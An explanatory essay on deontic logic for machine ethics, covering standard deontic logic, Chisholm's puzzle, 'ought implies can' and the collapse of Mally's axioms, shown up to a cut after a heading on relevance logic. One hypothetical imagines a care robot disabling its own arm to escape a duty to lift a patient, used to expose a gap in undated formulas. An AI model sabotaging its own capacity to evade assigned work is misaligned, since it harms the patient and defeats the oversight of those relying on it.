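# Self-referential and one-way moral principles in formal systems for machine ethics

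## Moral codes written as formal systems

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between artificial intelligence and philosophy, try to make machines behave acceptably toward people. The field differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people use computers. Some researchers write moral principles in formal logic so that a program can prove what it ought to do. A set of moral principles stated in a logic with fixed rules of inference is a formal normative system, or "code" for short. Depending on the logic, two kinds of principle can lead to a contradiction or an absurdity in a short proof. The first kind refers to itself or to the code it belongs to. The second is a conditional between facts and duties that should hold in one direction only.

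### Why a machine would prove its duties

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety designed into it, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

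Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for research, because implicit agents are too modest a goal and full agents may never exist. An explicit agent acts "from" ethics and not merely according to it. His example was the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. The First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Moor noted that a household robot that took this law literally might conclude that it must leave home and travel the world preventing harm.

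Moor left open how a machine would acquire its principles, mentioning neural networks and genetic algorithms as well as programmed rules. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) call an approach top-down when designers build a chosen ethical theory into the machine, and bottom-up when the machine learns from cases. Logic serves the top-down approach most directly. In an early proposal, *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*, van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) combined logics of obligation, knowledge and action into a model of moral discourse and indicated how information systems might implement it.

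*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) states the programme most plainly. It proposes that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic (a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition) that humans have selected. It gives three reasons: ethicists already state their theories as sentences and reason from them, logic has a strong record in computer science, and proof justifies trust in a way that testing cannot, since a robot may pass every test and still fail on the next case.

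In this method, people first choose a moral code stated in ordinary language, and specialists translate it into formulas. The specialists add general truths, such as that "later than" is transitive, and facts about the setting, such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover then searches for a proof that a proposed action is permissible. If the search is inconclusive, the robot suspends the action and human overseers examine the question using an interactive reasoning system.

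Bringsjord and colleagues tried this on an imagined intensive care unit with two robots. One could end a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could withhold a costly painkiller from another patient to save money. The researchers wrote four candidate codes and checked whether each implied the best outcome, in which both patients receive proper care. Only the code that ruled out both misdeeds did. The test is small, and the successful code nearly states the answer, but it shows how people can choose the principles and use a prover to derive the consequences.

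The researchers acknowledged that the guarantee has limits. The method cannot be used where humans cannot formulate a code. Dyoub and colleagues add that deontic logic suits ethical systems based on laws better than those that judge an action by its consequences, though they also argue for logical rules because people can read them. Most important here, a proof that an action is permissible is useful only if the code does not also prove that the action is impermissible.

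The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from examples and prose and do not run on a deontic logic. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's written statement of intended behaviour, toward which the company trains its models. Anthropic likewise trains its Claude models with a written constitution that favours broad principles over rules followed mechanically. The proofs discussed here therefore concern formal codes and not those models.

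### Obligation, permission and the standard system

Deontic logic adds one basic operator to ordinary logic. Where A stands for a sentence such as "the patient gets her medicine", OA reads "it ought to be that A". The other two notions follow by definition, with ¬ for "not":

- A is permitted (PA) when ¬O¬A: it is not the case that A ought to be false.
- A is forbidden (FA) when O¬A: it ought to be that A is false.

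Most principles also need an "if". Classical logic supplies the material conditional, written A → B, which is false only when A is true and B is false. A and B need not be related. The sentence "if the patient asks for help, the robot ought to leave the room" is therefore true on any day when the patient does not ask for help, because its first half is false.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the benchmark against which logicians measure other systems. It has three kinds of axiom and two rules.

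| Axiom or rule | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tautologies | all classical tautologies | Whatever is true by its logical form alone holds |
| K | O(A → B) → (OA → OB) | If a conditional ought to hold, and its first part ought to hold, then so ought its second |
| D | OA → ¬O¬A | If A is obligatory, its negation is not |
| Modus ponens | from A and A → B, infer B | The ordinary use of "if … then" |
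| Necessitation | if A is a theorem, so is OA | Whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory |

Necessitation is easy to misread. Bringsjord and colleagues stress that it does not let anyone pass from "A is true" to "A ought to be", because it applies only to what the logic has proved. If a programmer stores "the patient is in pain" among a care robot's axioms and the robot applies necessitation to all of them, it will conclude that the patient ought to be in pain. The programmer has to enter facts about the ward as premises instead, because the rule does not apply to premises.

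K and necessitation together imply that if A → B is provable, then so is OA → OB. (Necessitation gives O(A → B), and K turns this into OA → OB.) This rule means that whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) reviews well-known objections to it. In Ross's paradox, the oldest of these, the duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, which one could apparently fulfill by burning it. Critics also object to necessitation because it makes at least the truths of logic obligatory, even in a universe with nobody to have obligations.

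SDL deliberately omits two principles: OA → A, which would mean that people always do what they ought, and A → PA, which would mean that whatever happens is permissible. In the usual semantics, each situation, or "possible world", has at least one world that is acceptable by its standards, and OA is true in a situation when A is true in every world acceptable by those standards. Suppose the medicine does not arrive at a ward, and the only acceptable world is one where it does. Then "the medicine ought to arrive" is true of the ward but "the medicine arrives" is false, so SDL does not prove OA → A.

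The same semantics shows that SDL is consistent on its own. All its theorems are true in every model of this kind, and no model makes both a sentence and its negation true. Contradictions arise from what people add to SDL.

### Contradiction, conflict and triviality

A code can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. It contains a *contradiction* if it proves both A and ¬A for some sentence A, and is consistent otherwise. It contains a *conflict of duties* if it proves both OA and O¬A for some A. It is *trivial* if it proves every sentence.

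Two obligations can conflict without contradicting each other. "The patient ought to get the sedative" conflicts with "she ought not to get it", but its contradictory is "it is not the case that she ought to get it". People who make incompatible promises seem to have conflicting obligations of this kind without any logical contradiction.

Triviality is the worst of the three for a machine that acts on what it can prove. From a trivial code, the machine can prove both that switching off the ventilator is permissible and that it is forbidden, so its proofs cannot guide what it does.

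In classical logic a contradiction leads to triviality at once, by a principle called explosion. Suppose that a code proves both A and ¬A, and let B be any sentence at all:

1. A (half of the contradiction).
2. A or B (this follows from A, whatever B may be).
3. B (the other half of the contradiction, ¬A, rules out A).

The step from line 2 to line 3 is invalid in relevance logics, where A implies B only if the proof of B uses A.

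In SDL, a conflict of duties starts the same chain of inferences. If the code proves OA, principle D gives ¬O¬A, which contradicts the O¬A that the code also proves. Deleting D blocks this argument, but the conflict still makes everything obligatory. Since A → (¬A → B) is a tautology, OA yields O(¬A → B), and axiom K then combines this with O¬A to yield OB for any B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this deontic explosion. The code can then no longer guide action, though it may still be consistent about the facts, since nothing follows about whether the patient is asleep.

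Logicians have blocked deontic explosion by weakening one of the principles behind it. Some forbid inferring a duty to do two things together from separate duties to do each, some restrict the rule that the consequences of duties are duties, and others reject the rule that a contradiction implies everything. Each approach also blocks some unobjectionable inferences. Suppose someone has made two incompatible promises about meeting Jones. He also ought to visit Tom and ought, if he visits Tom, to hand him a letter. It should follow that he ought to hand Tom the letter, since this has nothing to do with Jones, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the three approaches in its plain form allows that conclusion.

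Conflicts can also arise where no one has written OA and O¬A side by side. Bringsjord and colleagues show this with a hospital version of a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Let s be "Jones performs the surgery" and t be "Jones tells the patient that he will":

1. Os: Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient so.
3. ¬s → O¬t: if he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
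4. ¬s: he does not perform it.

This story is possible and has probably happened. But K applied to line 2 gives Os → Ot, which together with line 1 gives Ot. Lines 3 and 4 give O¬t by modus ponens. With D, this conflict becomes a contradiction, which makes the code trivial by explosion. The fault must lie in how SDL represents the story. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that any logic for controlling robots must handle such cases, if only because the humans around a robot will sometimes neglect their duties.

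### Two principles from a care robot's code

Line 3 of Chisholm's puzzle runs from a fact to a duty, as a great many ordinary rules do. Consider a robot that looks after patients at home, with this rule in its code: "if the patient asks for help, help ought to be given". In symbols it is

ask → O(help).

The converse, O(help) → ask, should not hold, because a patient who has fainted cannot ask for help but still ought to get it. A rule like this is a *one-way principle*, a conditional linking facts, powers, commands or duties that should hold in one direction but not the other. "One-way" is a description here, not an established term in logic. The material conditional alone respects the direction, since ask → O(help) does not entail its converse, but the converse might still follow when the rule is combined with other axioms.

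The robot's code also includes the rule "obey every rule of this code". This is a *self-referential principle*, one that refers to itself or to a set of principles that includes it. Since the rule is part of the code, it applies to itself.

SDL cannot express this rule. Its operator O attaches to sentences about the world, and the language has no terms for "every rule" or "this code". The nearest formula is O(OA → A), which reads roughly "it ought to be that, if A is obligatory, A is the case". This formula covers one sentence A at a time and does not refer to the code. It is not a theorem of SDL, but one can add it as an axiom, which makes it a theorem that whatever ought to be obligatory is obligatory (OOA → OA).

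Bringsjord and colleagues note that even a more modest rule, Asimov's First Law, requires a logic that can generalise over robots, humans and states of affairs. To express "obey every rule of this code" in full, a logic must either generalise over its own principles or name its sentences and treat obligation as a property of the named sentences.

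## Principles that hold in one direction only

The care robot's rule about requests for help is a conditional from a fact to a duty. Moral codes also contain conditionals from duties to facts, from duties to abilities, and from commands to duties. Each can cause harm if its converse also follows. In the table, ◇A means that A is possible, and CA means that some authority, such as the head nurse, has commanded A.

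| Kind | Formula | Test case | Unwanted converse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact to duty | A → OB | If the robot promised to bring the medicine, it ought to bring it | OB → A: if it ought to bring the medicine, it promised to |
| Duty to fact | OA → A | If the robot ought to lock the door, it locks the door | A → OA: if it locks the door, it ought to |
| Duty to ability | OA → ◇A | If the robot ought to lift the patient, it can lift her | ◇A → OA: if it can lift her, it ought to |
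| Command to duty | CA → OA | If the nurse tells the robot to fetch a blanket, it ought to fetch one | OA → CA: if it ought to fetch one, the nurse told it to |

The converse, from duty to fact, fails because a duty can arise from different sources. The robot may owe the patient her medicine because a doctor prescribed it, even if there was no promise.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) omits OA → A, the principle that whatever is obligatory is the case. If a designer added it as an axiom to guarantee a robot's obedience, and the robot left the door unlocked, the prover would infer that the robot had no duty to lock it. The weaker O(OA → A), the principle that obligations ought to be fulfilled, allows for failure.

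The converse, A → OA, is more damaging because it makes duty and fact equivalent, a result known as collapse. If A → OA holds for every sentence, then so does ¬A → O¬A. By principle D, O¬A implies ¬OA, so ¬A → ¬OA, which is equivalent to OA → A. Ernst Mally's axioms of 1926 also lead to collapse, through a different derivation. Adding only OA → A to SDL does not cause collapse, since the robot can still do things that it has no duty to do.

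"Ought" may imply "can", but the converse is inconsistent with principle D, which rules out conflicting duties, whenever the robot has a choice. If "can" implied "ought", a robot that can open a window and can also leave it shut would have a duty to do both.

There can also be duties that nobody commanded. As in Ross's paradox, a duty to fetch the blanket implies a duty to fetch it or burn it, and if every duty were commanded, the nurse would have commanded that too. In the proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues, 2021), Edgar Avendaño-Mejía and Yolanda Torres-Falcón trace such puzzles to a confusion between two properties of norms. A norm is valid if it reflects the will of the authority, and satisfied if the people it addresses do what it requires. A robot that fetches the blanket satisfies "fetch it or burn it", but this does not make that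 sentence one of the nurse's commands.

### Conditions that are never met

Suppose the robot has never promised anything. Then "if the robot promised, it ought to burn the house down" and "if the robot promised, it ought not to burn the house down" are both true when read as material conditionals, because the "if" part is false. The robot is therefore committed to everything on the condition that it promised, which is called vacuous commitment.

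No actual duty follows without a promise, because modus ponens needs the promise as a premise. But the code cannot represent what duties a promise would create. A robot deciding whether to make a promise needs to know what it would then be obliged to do, and every possible answer comes out true. The conditional is also true whenever its second half is true. If the robot ought to bring the medicine anyway, then "if it is Tuesday, the robot ought to bring the medicine" is true, even though the day is irrelevant to the duty.

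Chisholm's puzzle shows the problem with this. Writing the rule about telling the patient as s → Ot (if Jones performs the surgery, he ought to tell her that he will) makes the rule redundant when it should be an independent premise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about a version of the story. Jones does not perform the surgery, and s → Ot follows from that fact alone.

A formal system can keep principles one-way by separating rules from sentences that can be true or false. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) represents a robot's moral principles as pairs of a condition and a duty. A principle applies in a state of the world if and only if its condition holds there, and if several apply, the highest-ranked one takes precedence. A failed condition does not add further pairs to the list.

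### "Ought implies can"

The principle that people ought to do only what they can do has roots in Aristotle and Roman law, though philosophers usually credit it to Kant. Its meaning depends heavily on the word "can". Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalise ten readings in a logic of agency whose basic operator, [i]A, means that agent i sees to it that A. Five of them show the range:

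| "Ought" implies | Formula | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | OA → ¬O¬A | Conflicting duties |
| Actual possibility | OA → ◇A | A duty to open the window when one is tied to a chair |
| Ability | OA → ◇[i]A | A duty to bring about a lunar eclipse |
| Violability | OA → ◇¬A | A duty to bring about what will happen anyway |
| Control | OA → (◇[i]A and ◇[i]¬A) | A duty whose fulfilment and violation are not both in the agent's power |

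The weakest reading of "ought implies can" is principle D, which standard deontic logic (SDL) already contains. The reading on which "can" means actual possibility is also safe to add. The logician Stig Kanger defined "A is obligatory" as "necessarily, if all normative demands are met, then A", and assumed that it is possible to meet them all. It follows that whatever is obligatory is possible.

Violability, the principle that every duty can be violated, conflicts with standard deontic logic (SDL). SDL's rule of necessitation makes every tautology obligatory, including "the patient is asleep or she is not". Violating that duty would require her to be neither asleep nor not asleep, which no ordinary logic of possibility allows. A code that includes this reading of violability, or the stronger one about control, therefore cannot include necessitation.

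SDL's operator also fits the readings about ability poorly, because it represents what ought to be but not who ought to bring it about. Vranas (2024) imagines a race in which every runner has promised to finish first, and each of them can. It ought then to be that they all tie for first, but they may be unable to coordinate a tie. He concludes that the principle fails for impersonal obligations, and proposes instead that whatever is obligatory at a given time must still be open at that time, meaning that it could turn out either way.

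"Ought implies can" is most useful in its contrapositive form, ¬◇A → ¬OA, which means that if the robot cannot do A, it has no duty to do A. This is reasonable if its arm has broken down. But suppose the robot ought to lift a patient at nine o'clock and disables its own arm at half past eight to avoid the work. It cannot lift her, so the code implies that it has no duty to, and the formula does not record that it did anything wrong.

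*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) answers this objection by attaching a time to both duty and ability. An agent has a duty at a given time only if, at that time, it has the ability and opportunity to fulfil the duty. At eight o'clock the robot can lift the patient at nine, so it may already have a duty to do so. The duty lapses when the robot's arm stops working at half past eight, but it is not cancelled retroactively.

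On Vranas's account the robot also had a duty, up to that moment, not to do anything that would make it fail, and it violated this duty by disabling its arm. Such a duty follows in Kanger's system from the theorem that if A necessarily brings B with it, a duty to do A implies a duty to do B. If lifting the patient necessarily requires a working arm, the robot ought to keep its arm working. After half past eight the robot no longer has the original duty, but it will typically have new duties that it can fulfil, such as calling a nurse.

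Some philosophers hold that the original duty lasts until the deadline. Vranas replies that everyone must agree that it ends eventually, since at one minute past nine nobody has a duty to do something by nine. To argue for the earlier time, he describes a borrower who has promised to return a rare book by nine but has left it in a distant country. At half past eight the borrower can buy the only other copy, which the lender would accept just as gladly, and clearly ought to do so. If the original duty still held, the borrower would owe the lender both copies. Vranas grants that this does not settle every case and only shifts the burden of proof to his opponents. For the robot, the example shows at least that a code needs dates on its duties, because an undated formula does not distinguish a duty the robot never had from one it evaded.

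"Ought implies can" also limits the other one-way principles. Combined with CA → OA, it yields CA → ◇A, which means that whatever the authority commands is possible. If the robot cannot carry a piano upstairs, the code then implies that nobody told it to. If the nurse did tell it to, the code is inconsistent. Vranas discusses a deity who commands someone to drink the Pacific Ocean within a minute. He concludes that the person has no duty to obey, and that an unrestricted principle of obedience is false. He leaves open a restricted version, (CA and ◇A) → OA, which blocks the contradiction. Promises need the same restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* asks whether Romeo would have to square the circle if he had solemnly promised Juliet to do it.

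### Narrow and wide scope

The sentence "if the patient asks for help, help ought to be given" can be formalised in two ways. In ask → O(help), the operator has narrow scope and covers only the second half. In O(ask → help), it has wide scope and covers the whole conditional. The two formulas allow different conclusions:

| Further premise | With A → OB | With O(A → B) |
|---|---|---|
| A | OB | No conclusion about OB |
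| OA | No conclusion about OB | OB |
| O¬B | ¬A (by principle D) | O¬A |

Inferring OB from A is called factual detachment, and inferring it from OA is called deontic detachment. A robot that responds to what happens around it needs factual detachment, which wide scope does not provide. Suppose the patient asks for help, but in every acceptable world she neither asks for help nor gets it. Then O(ask → help) is true, because the material conditional holds in all those worlds, but O(help) is false. Narrow scope does not provide deontic detachment. Suppose the patient ought to ask but does not, and in every acceptable world she asks and gets no help. Then ask → O(help) is vacuously true, but O(help) is again false.

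Wide scope would allow factual detachment if the robot could treat past events as necessary. In Kanger's system, whatever is necessary is obligatory, so once the patient had asked, she ought to have asked, and O(help) would follow. The same reasoning would also imply that a patient who has fallen ought to have fallen.

The last row of the table shows how each formula can work backwards. Suppose a doctor has forbidden the robot to help the patient out of bed. With narrow scope, the code implies that the patient has not asked for help, and it contains a contradiction if she has. With wide scope, it implies that she ought not to ask. Neither is a sensible conclusion to draw from a rule about how to respond to requests.

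Vacuous commitment also arises with wide scope, but the condition must be forbidden, not merely false. If the patient ought not to ask for help, perhaps because the doctor told her to rest quietly, then O(ask → B) holds for every B, including burning down the house.

A code cannot simply adopt both kinds of detachment for all its conditional duties, because together they produce conflicting duties in cases like Chisholm's, where one duty depends on the violation of another (a contrary-to-duty obligation). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have tended to choose one kind, and those who choose factual detachment usually keep the narrow form but replace the material conditional with a stronger one.

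### Prior's argument about "is" and "ought"

David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Pigden (1989) illustrates the point in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* with "God commands that I do X". To conclude "I ought to do X", one has to add "if God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X", which is itself a moral principle. If Hume was right, a robot cannot learn the rules that connect facts or commands to duties by observing its surroundings, so people have to put those rules into the code.

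*The autonomy of ethics* (Prior 1960) denies that there is a strict gap of this kind, which would mean that no valid argument leads from consistent, nonmoral premises to a moral conclusion. Let A be "tea-drinking is common in England" and OB be "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". Is the sentence "A or OB" moral?

- If it is, there is a valid argument from the nonmoral premise A to the moral conclusion "A or OB".
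- If it is not, there is a valid argument from the nonmoral premises "A or OB" and ¬A to the moral conclusion OB.

The strict claim fails either way. In classical logic, "A or OB" is equivalent to the material conditional ¬A → OB, so both arguments are familiar. Deriving the conditional from A is vacuous commitment, and deriving OB from the conditional and ¬A is factual detachment.

Prior's dilemma assumes that every sentence is either moral or nonmoral. Greg Restall and Gillian Russell dropped this assumption. They defined "descriptive" and "normative" so that some sentences are neither, and proved that no consistent set of descriptive sentences entails a normative one. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell derives a version of this result from a general theorem that also covers several other barriers to inference. But Brown observes in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that Prior attacked a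 different claim, since he meant his categories to cover every sentence.

In another reply, discussed by Maitzen, Karmo argues that whether a sentence is ethical depends on the facts. The sentence about tea and New Zealanders is ethical in some possible worlds and not in others. Where tea-drinking is common, that fact alone makes the sentence true, whatever anyone ought to do. Where it is not common, the sentence is true only if the moral claim is true. Prior's arguments remain valid, but neither goes from true, nonethical premises to an ethical conclusion.

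Pigden accepts that the arguments are valid but denies that they matter. The same fact about tea also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, but we learn nothing about hedgehogs from this. He calls an expression vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type would leave the argument valid. He then proves that an expression missing from the premises can appear in the conclusion only vacuously. Reinterpreting such an expression leaves the premises true, so if it could make the conclusion false, the argument would be invalid. Prior's other argument, from "A or OB" and ¬A to OB, already has the word "ought" in a premise.

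Maitzen objects that Pigden begs the question by letting the moral status of a sentence depend on its role in the very arguments under dispute. A more important difficulty for formal codes is that Pigden's proof treats "ought" as an ordinary predicate, whereas in SDL it is a logical operator with its own axioms. In SDL, O(A or ¬A) follows from any premises, and its operator is not vacuous, since replacing it with "it is forbidden that" would make the sentence false. Pigden responds by rejecting deontic logic, but this does not help someone who is programming a robot in it. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, Vranas (2010) raises a related objection to Restall and Russell's theorem, that "A is necessary" is descriptive but entails "A is obligatory".

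"Ought implies can" also crosses the gap between facts and duties if, as Vranas holds, it is true by virtue of the concepts involved. The fact that the robot cannot lift the patient then entails that it has no duty to lift her. Some philosophers reject the principle for this reason. Vranas replies that the same reasoning would count against the much less controversial claim that duties must be logically possible, and that we should instead reject the strict gap. The principle can only remove duties, so the code still needs a rule from fact to duty if a fact about the ward is to give the robot a duty.

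## How Mally's axioms made duty and fact equivalent

In the first formal deontic logic, both A → OA and OA → A are provable, although neither is an axiom. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally (1879–1944) published the system in 1926 in a book whose title translates as *The Basic Laws of Ought*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic*, he started by trying to clearly understand the word "self-determination", which everybody was using in 1919. He concluded that ethics needed axioms for "ought", and he hoped to build an exact system of pure ethics on them.

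### The five axioms

Mally added his axioms to classical logic, so his "if … then" was the material conditional. He used a constant, written u here, for whatever is unconditionally obligatory, and defined "A requires B" as A → OB. In modern notation, with ↔ for "if and only if", the axioms are:

| Axiom | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| I | ((A → OB) and (B → C)) → (A → OC) | If A requires B, and if B then C, then A requires C |
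| II | ((A → OB) and (A → OC)) → (A → O(B and C)) | If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires both together |
| III | (A → OB) ↔ O(A → B) | A requires B if and only if it ought to be that, if A, then B |
| IV | Ou | The unconditionally obligatory ought to be the case |
| V | ¬(u → O¬u) | The unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation |

In his original axiom IV, Mally claimed only that something ought to be the case. Later logicians replaced this axiom with Ou, because Mally treats u as a constant everywhere else.

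Mally read OA both as "A ought to be the case" and as "I want A to be the case", and he defended the first two axioms by comparing willing with wishing. People can wish for something without wishing for its unpleasant consequences, but whoever wills it correctly wills the consequences too (axiom I). People can also wish for each of two things without wishing for both together, but someone who wills rationally must combine them or give one up (axiom II). He included axiom IV because the first three establish only that if one thing ought to be the case, so ought another. Axiom V rules out contradictory norms.

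Mally valued axiom III mainly as a convenience in proofs. The axiom makes the narrow-scope and wide-scope readings of a conditional duty equivalent, although only the narrow one is automatically true when the condition is false.

### Two short proofs

The first proof leads from fact to duty. Let A be any sentence.

1. A (assumption).
2. u → A (from line 1, because a material conditional is true whenever its second half is).
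3. Ou → Ou (a tautology).
4. Ou → OA (axiom I, applied to lines 3 and 2).
5. Ou (axiom IV).
6. OA (from lines 4 and 5).

Since A was only an assumption, this proves A → OA. Line 2 uses only the material conditional. If u is "no patient goes hungry" and A is "it is raining", then on a rainy day "if no patient goes hungry, it is raining" is true, and axiom I makes the rain obligatory.

The proof works with any duty OB, not just u, so axiom I and a single duty of any kind make every fact obligatory. Deleting axiom IV does not prevent this, because axiom III also supplies a duty. It turns the tautology OA → OA into O(OA → A), the principle that obligations ought to be fulfilled.

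The second proof leads from duty to fact, by showing that no duty can go unfulfilled.

1. OA (assumption).
2. ¬A (assumption).
3. u → OA (from line 1, because the second half is true).
4. A → ¬u (from line 2, because the first half is false).
5. u → O¬u (axiom I, applied to lines 3 and 4).
6. ¬(u → O¬u) (axiom V).

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so OA and ¬A cannot both be true, and OA → A follows in classical logic. In this proof, lines 3 and 4 depend only on the material conditional.

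Axiom V is also stronger than Mally intended. Denying the material conditional u → O¬u implies its antecedent, u, so the axiom entails that whatever is unconditionally obligatory is actually the case. The weaker axiom ¬O¬u, which states only that the negation of u is not obligatory, also entails u, because by the first proof ¬u would imply O¬u.

In *Notes on Mally's Deontic Logic and the Collapse of Seinsollen and Sein* (2013), Stefania Centrone examined which axioms cause the collapse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, axioms I to IV alone do not yield OA → A, and axioms I, II and V alone do not yield A → OA. Axiom I is the only axiom used in the proofs of both formulas, and neither proof uses axiom II.

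### A robot that can do no wrong

Mally's system is consistent, because reading OA as A and u as any tautology turns all five axioms into truths of classical logic. A programmer who checked the system only for contradictions would find nothing wrong with it.

Suppose the care robot reasons with this logic. If it leaves the front door unlocked at night, A → OA implies that it ought to have done so. The formula also implies that if a patient falls, she ought to have fallen, and that whatever the robot does was its duty.

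The other half of the collapse implies that nobody ever breaks a duty. If the code contains a duty to lock the door and a sensor reports that the door is unlocked, the code and the report contradict each other, and every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). The robot therefore cannot record a neglected duty or work out what to do about one.

Permission (PA) also becomes equivalent to fact (A), so the robot is permitted to do exactly what it does. Bringsjord and colleagues require the robot to prove an action permissible before performing it, which would now mean proving that the action will take place.

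Under Mally's axioms, the rule ask → O(help) is equivalent to ask → help, which means that a patient who asks will be helped. The converse still does not follow, since a patient may be helped without asking. But the rule no longer expresses a duty, and a single patient who asks and is not helped would make it false.

### Menger's objection and Mally's defence

The mathematician Karl Menger published this equivalence in 1939. He observed that if A and OA are equivalent, the sign for "ought" "may be cancelled or inserted in any formula at any place we please". Lokhorst (1999), in *Ernst Mally’s Deontik (1926)*, calls the "ought" operator purely decorative.

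Menger also used one of Mally's own remarks to criticize his system. Mally had correctly said that having a duty to do one of two things differs from having a duty to do the first or having a duty to do the second. For example, a robot that ought to bring tea or water may have no specific duty to bring tea and no specific duty to bring water. In Mally's system, however, the two are equivalent, and if the robot brings tea, then it had a duty to bring tea.

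Almost all deontic logicians accepted this criticism. In *Mally's Deontic Logic*, Lokhorst and Goble (2004) write that a generally accepted minimum requirement for any deontic logic is that neither A → OA nor OA → A is provable. When Menger (1979) reprinted *A Logic of the Doubtful on Optative and Imperative Logic* in his selected papers, he wrote that it had "obvious shortcomings" but that some of its ideas might be of historical interest.

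Mally had nearly discovered the collapse himself. He derived 36 numbered theorems and called 13 of them surprising or even paradoxical. He thought the most surprising were u ↔ V, where V is an arbitrary tautology, and its counterpart for the unconditionally forbidden. He remarked that they seem to identify what ought to be with what is. Elsewhere he wrote that the facts ought to be the case and that everything obligatory is the case, which together state the collapse in words. But he attached these readings to weaker formulas and never wrote down A ↔ OA.

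His list of surprises also has a gap. It omits the theorem "A requires A", which by his own definition is A → OA.

Mally kept his axioms despite the surprising theorems. He believed he had found a concept of "correct willing", or willing in accordance with the facts, which differs from obligation in the everyday sense. Lisanyuk says in *Deontic ‘cocktail’ according to E. Mally’s receipt* that Mally spent the later chapters of his book arguing that the strange results came from the nature of obligation and will, not from the axioms. This defence may save the system as a theory of correct willing, but a care robot needs the everyday concept of obligation, which allows for people sometimes failing to do what they ought.

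### Is the conditional at fault?

Menger gave classical two-valued logic as one reason for the failure. Lokhorst agreed in 1999, arguing that Mally's principles sound more or less natural in ordinary language and fail only when "if" is read as the material conditional. The proofs support this view, since each depends on conditionals whose two parts need not be related. If the same five axioms are added to the relevance logic R, neither direction of the equivalence between duty and fact can be proved.

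Not every change of conditional is enough. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen suggested strict implication, on which "if A then B" is true only if A cannot be true while B is false. This blocks the step from A to u → A, but Lokhorst and Goble show that A → OA is still provable by another route:

1. OA → OA (true by its form).
2. O(OA → A) (axiom III).
3. (OA → A) → (A → A) (the second half is necessarily true, so anything strictly implies it).
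4. O(A → A) (axiom I, applied to lines 2 and 3).
5. A → OA (axiom III).

Intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law that every sentence is either true or false, blocks OA → A but not A → OA, because A still implies u → A. In the version of Mally's system that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, "obligatory" and "permitted" also become equivalent if permission has its usual definition.

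### Or are the axioms?

Mally's axiom I makes everything that in fact follows from a duty a duty as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Suppose that John ought to go to jail if he has stolen, but he is ill and will die if he goes to jail. Axiom I then implies that if John has stolen, he ought to die.

Jail and death are causally linked in this example, so the two halves of the conditional are relevant to each other. A conditional that requires relevance might therefore still be true, in which case axiom I would lead to the same conclusion. This suggests that the axiom is too strong even without the material conditional.

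A natural repair is to replace axiom I with a rule that applies only when B → C is provable. It may be true that John will die if he goes to jail, but this can't be proved by logic alone. The same restriction blocks the first proof, because u → A in that proof depends on the assumption A. Lokhorst and Goble suggest that Mally confused "if B then C" with "C follows logically from B".

Axiom III also has to change. Standard deontic logic (SDL) proves O(A → A). Adding axiom III to SDL would turn this into A → OA in one step, and principle D would then complete the collapse. There are two ways to avoid this:

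- Lokhorst and Goble keep axiom III but give up Mally's definition of "requires". In their system, "A requires B" means O(A → B), so the axiom no longer equates narrow with wide scope.
- Centrone keeps the definition and drops axiom III.

Both approaches lead essentially to standard deontic logic (SDL). They remove the collapse of duty into fact but keep SDL's other problems. Lokhorst and Goble's version gives obligation wide scope, so it lacks factual detachment. Centrone's version keeps the narrow-scope material conditional, so it still allows vacuous commitment.

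Lisanyuk's diagnosis lies between the two. In his prose, Mally distinguished requiring from ordinary implication between facts, but he then defined requiring in terms of that implication. She argues that he also merged two kinds of "ought", the goals an agent sets for itself and obligations that hold regardless of what anyone wants.

Lokhorst and Goble show that changing either the conditional or the axioms prevents the collapse, so the proofs alone don't establish which was at fault. They also count how often each repair departs from Mally's own judgments, by losing a formula he found plausible or keeping one he found surprising. Replacing the conditional with R's produces 12 departures, and changing the axioms produces 20. But Mally's original system, which proves all 13 of his surprising theorems, has only 13 departures. The counts therefore measure agreement with Mally better than they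 measure suitability for guiding a robot. Many of the surprising theorems that survive the change of axioms are also harmless, because they led to absurd conclusions only in combination with axiom I and the old definition of "requires".

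## Relevance logic as a repair for one-way principles

Both proofs of the collapse use conditionals whose two halves are unrelated. Relevance logics reject such conditionals. The best-known system is R, which the American logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed.

### Using every premise

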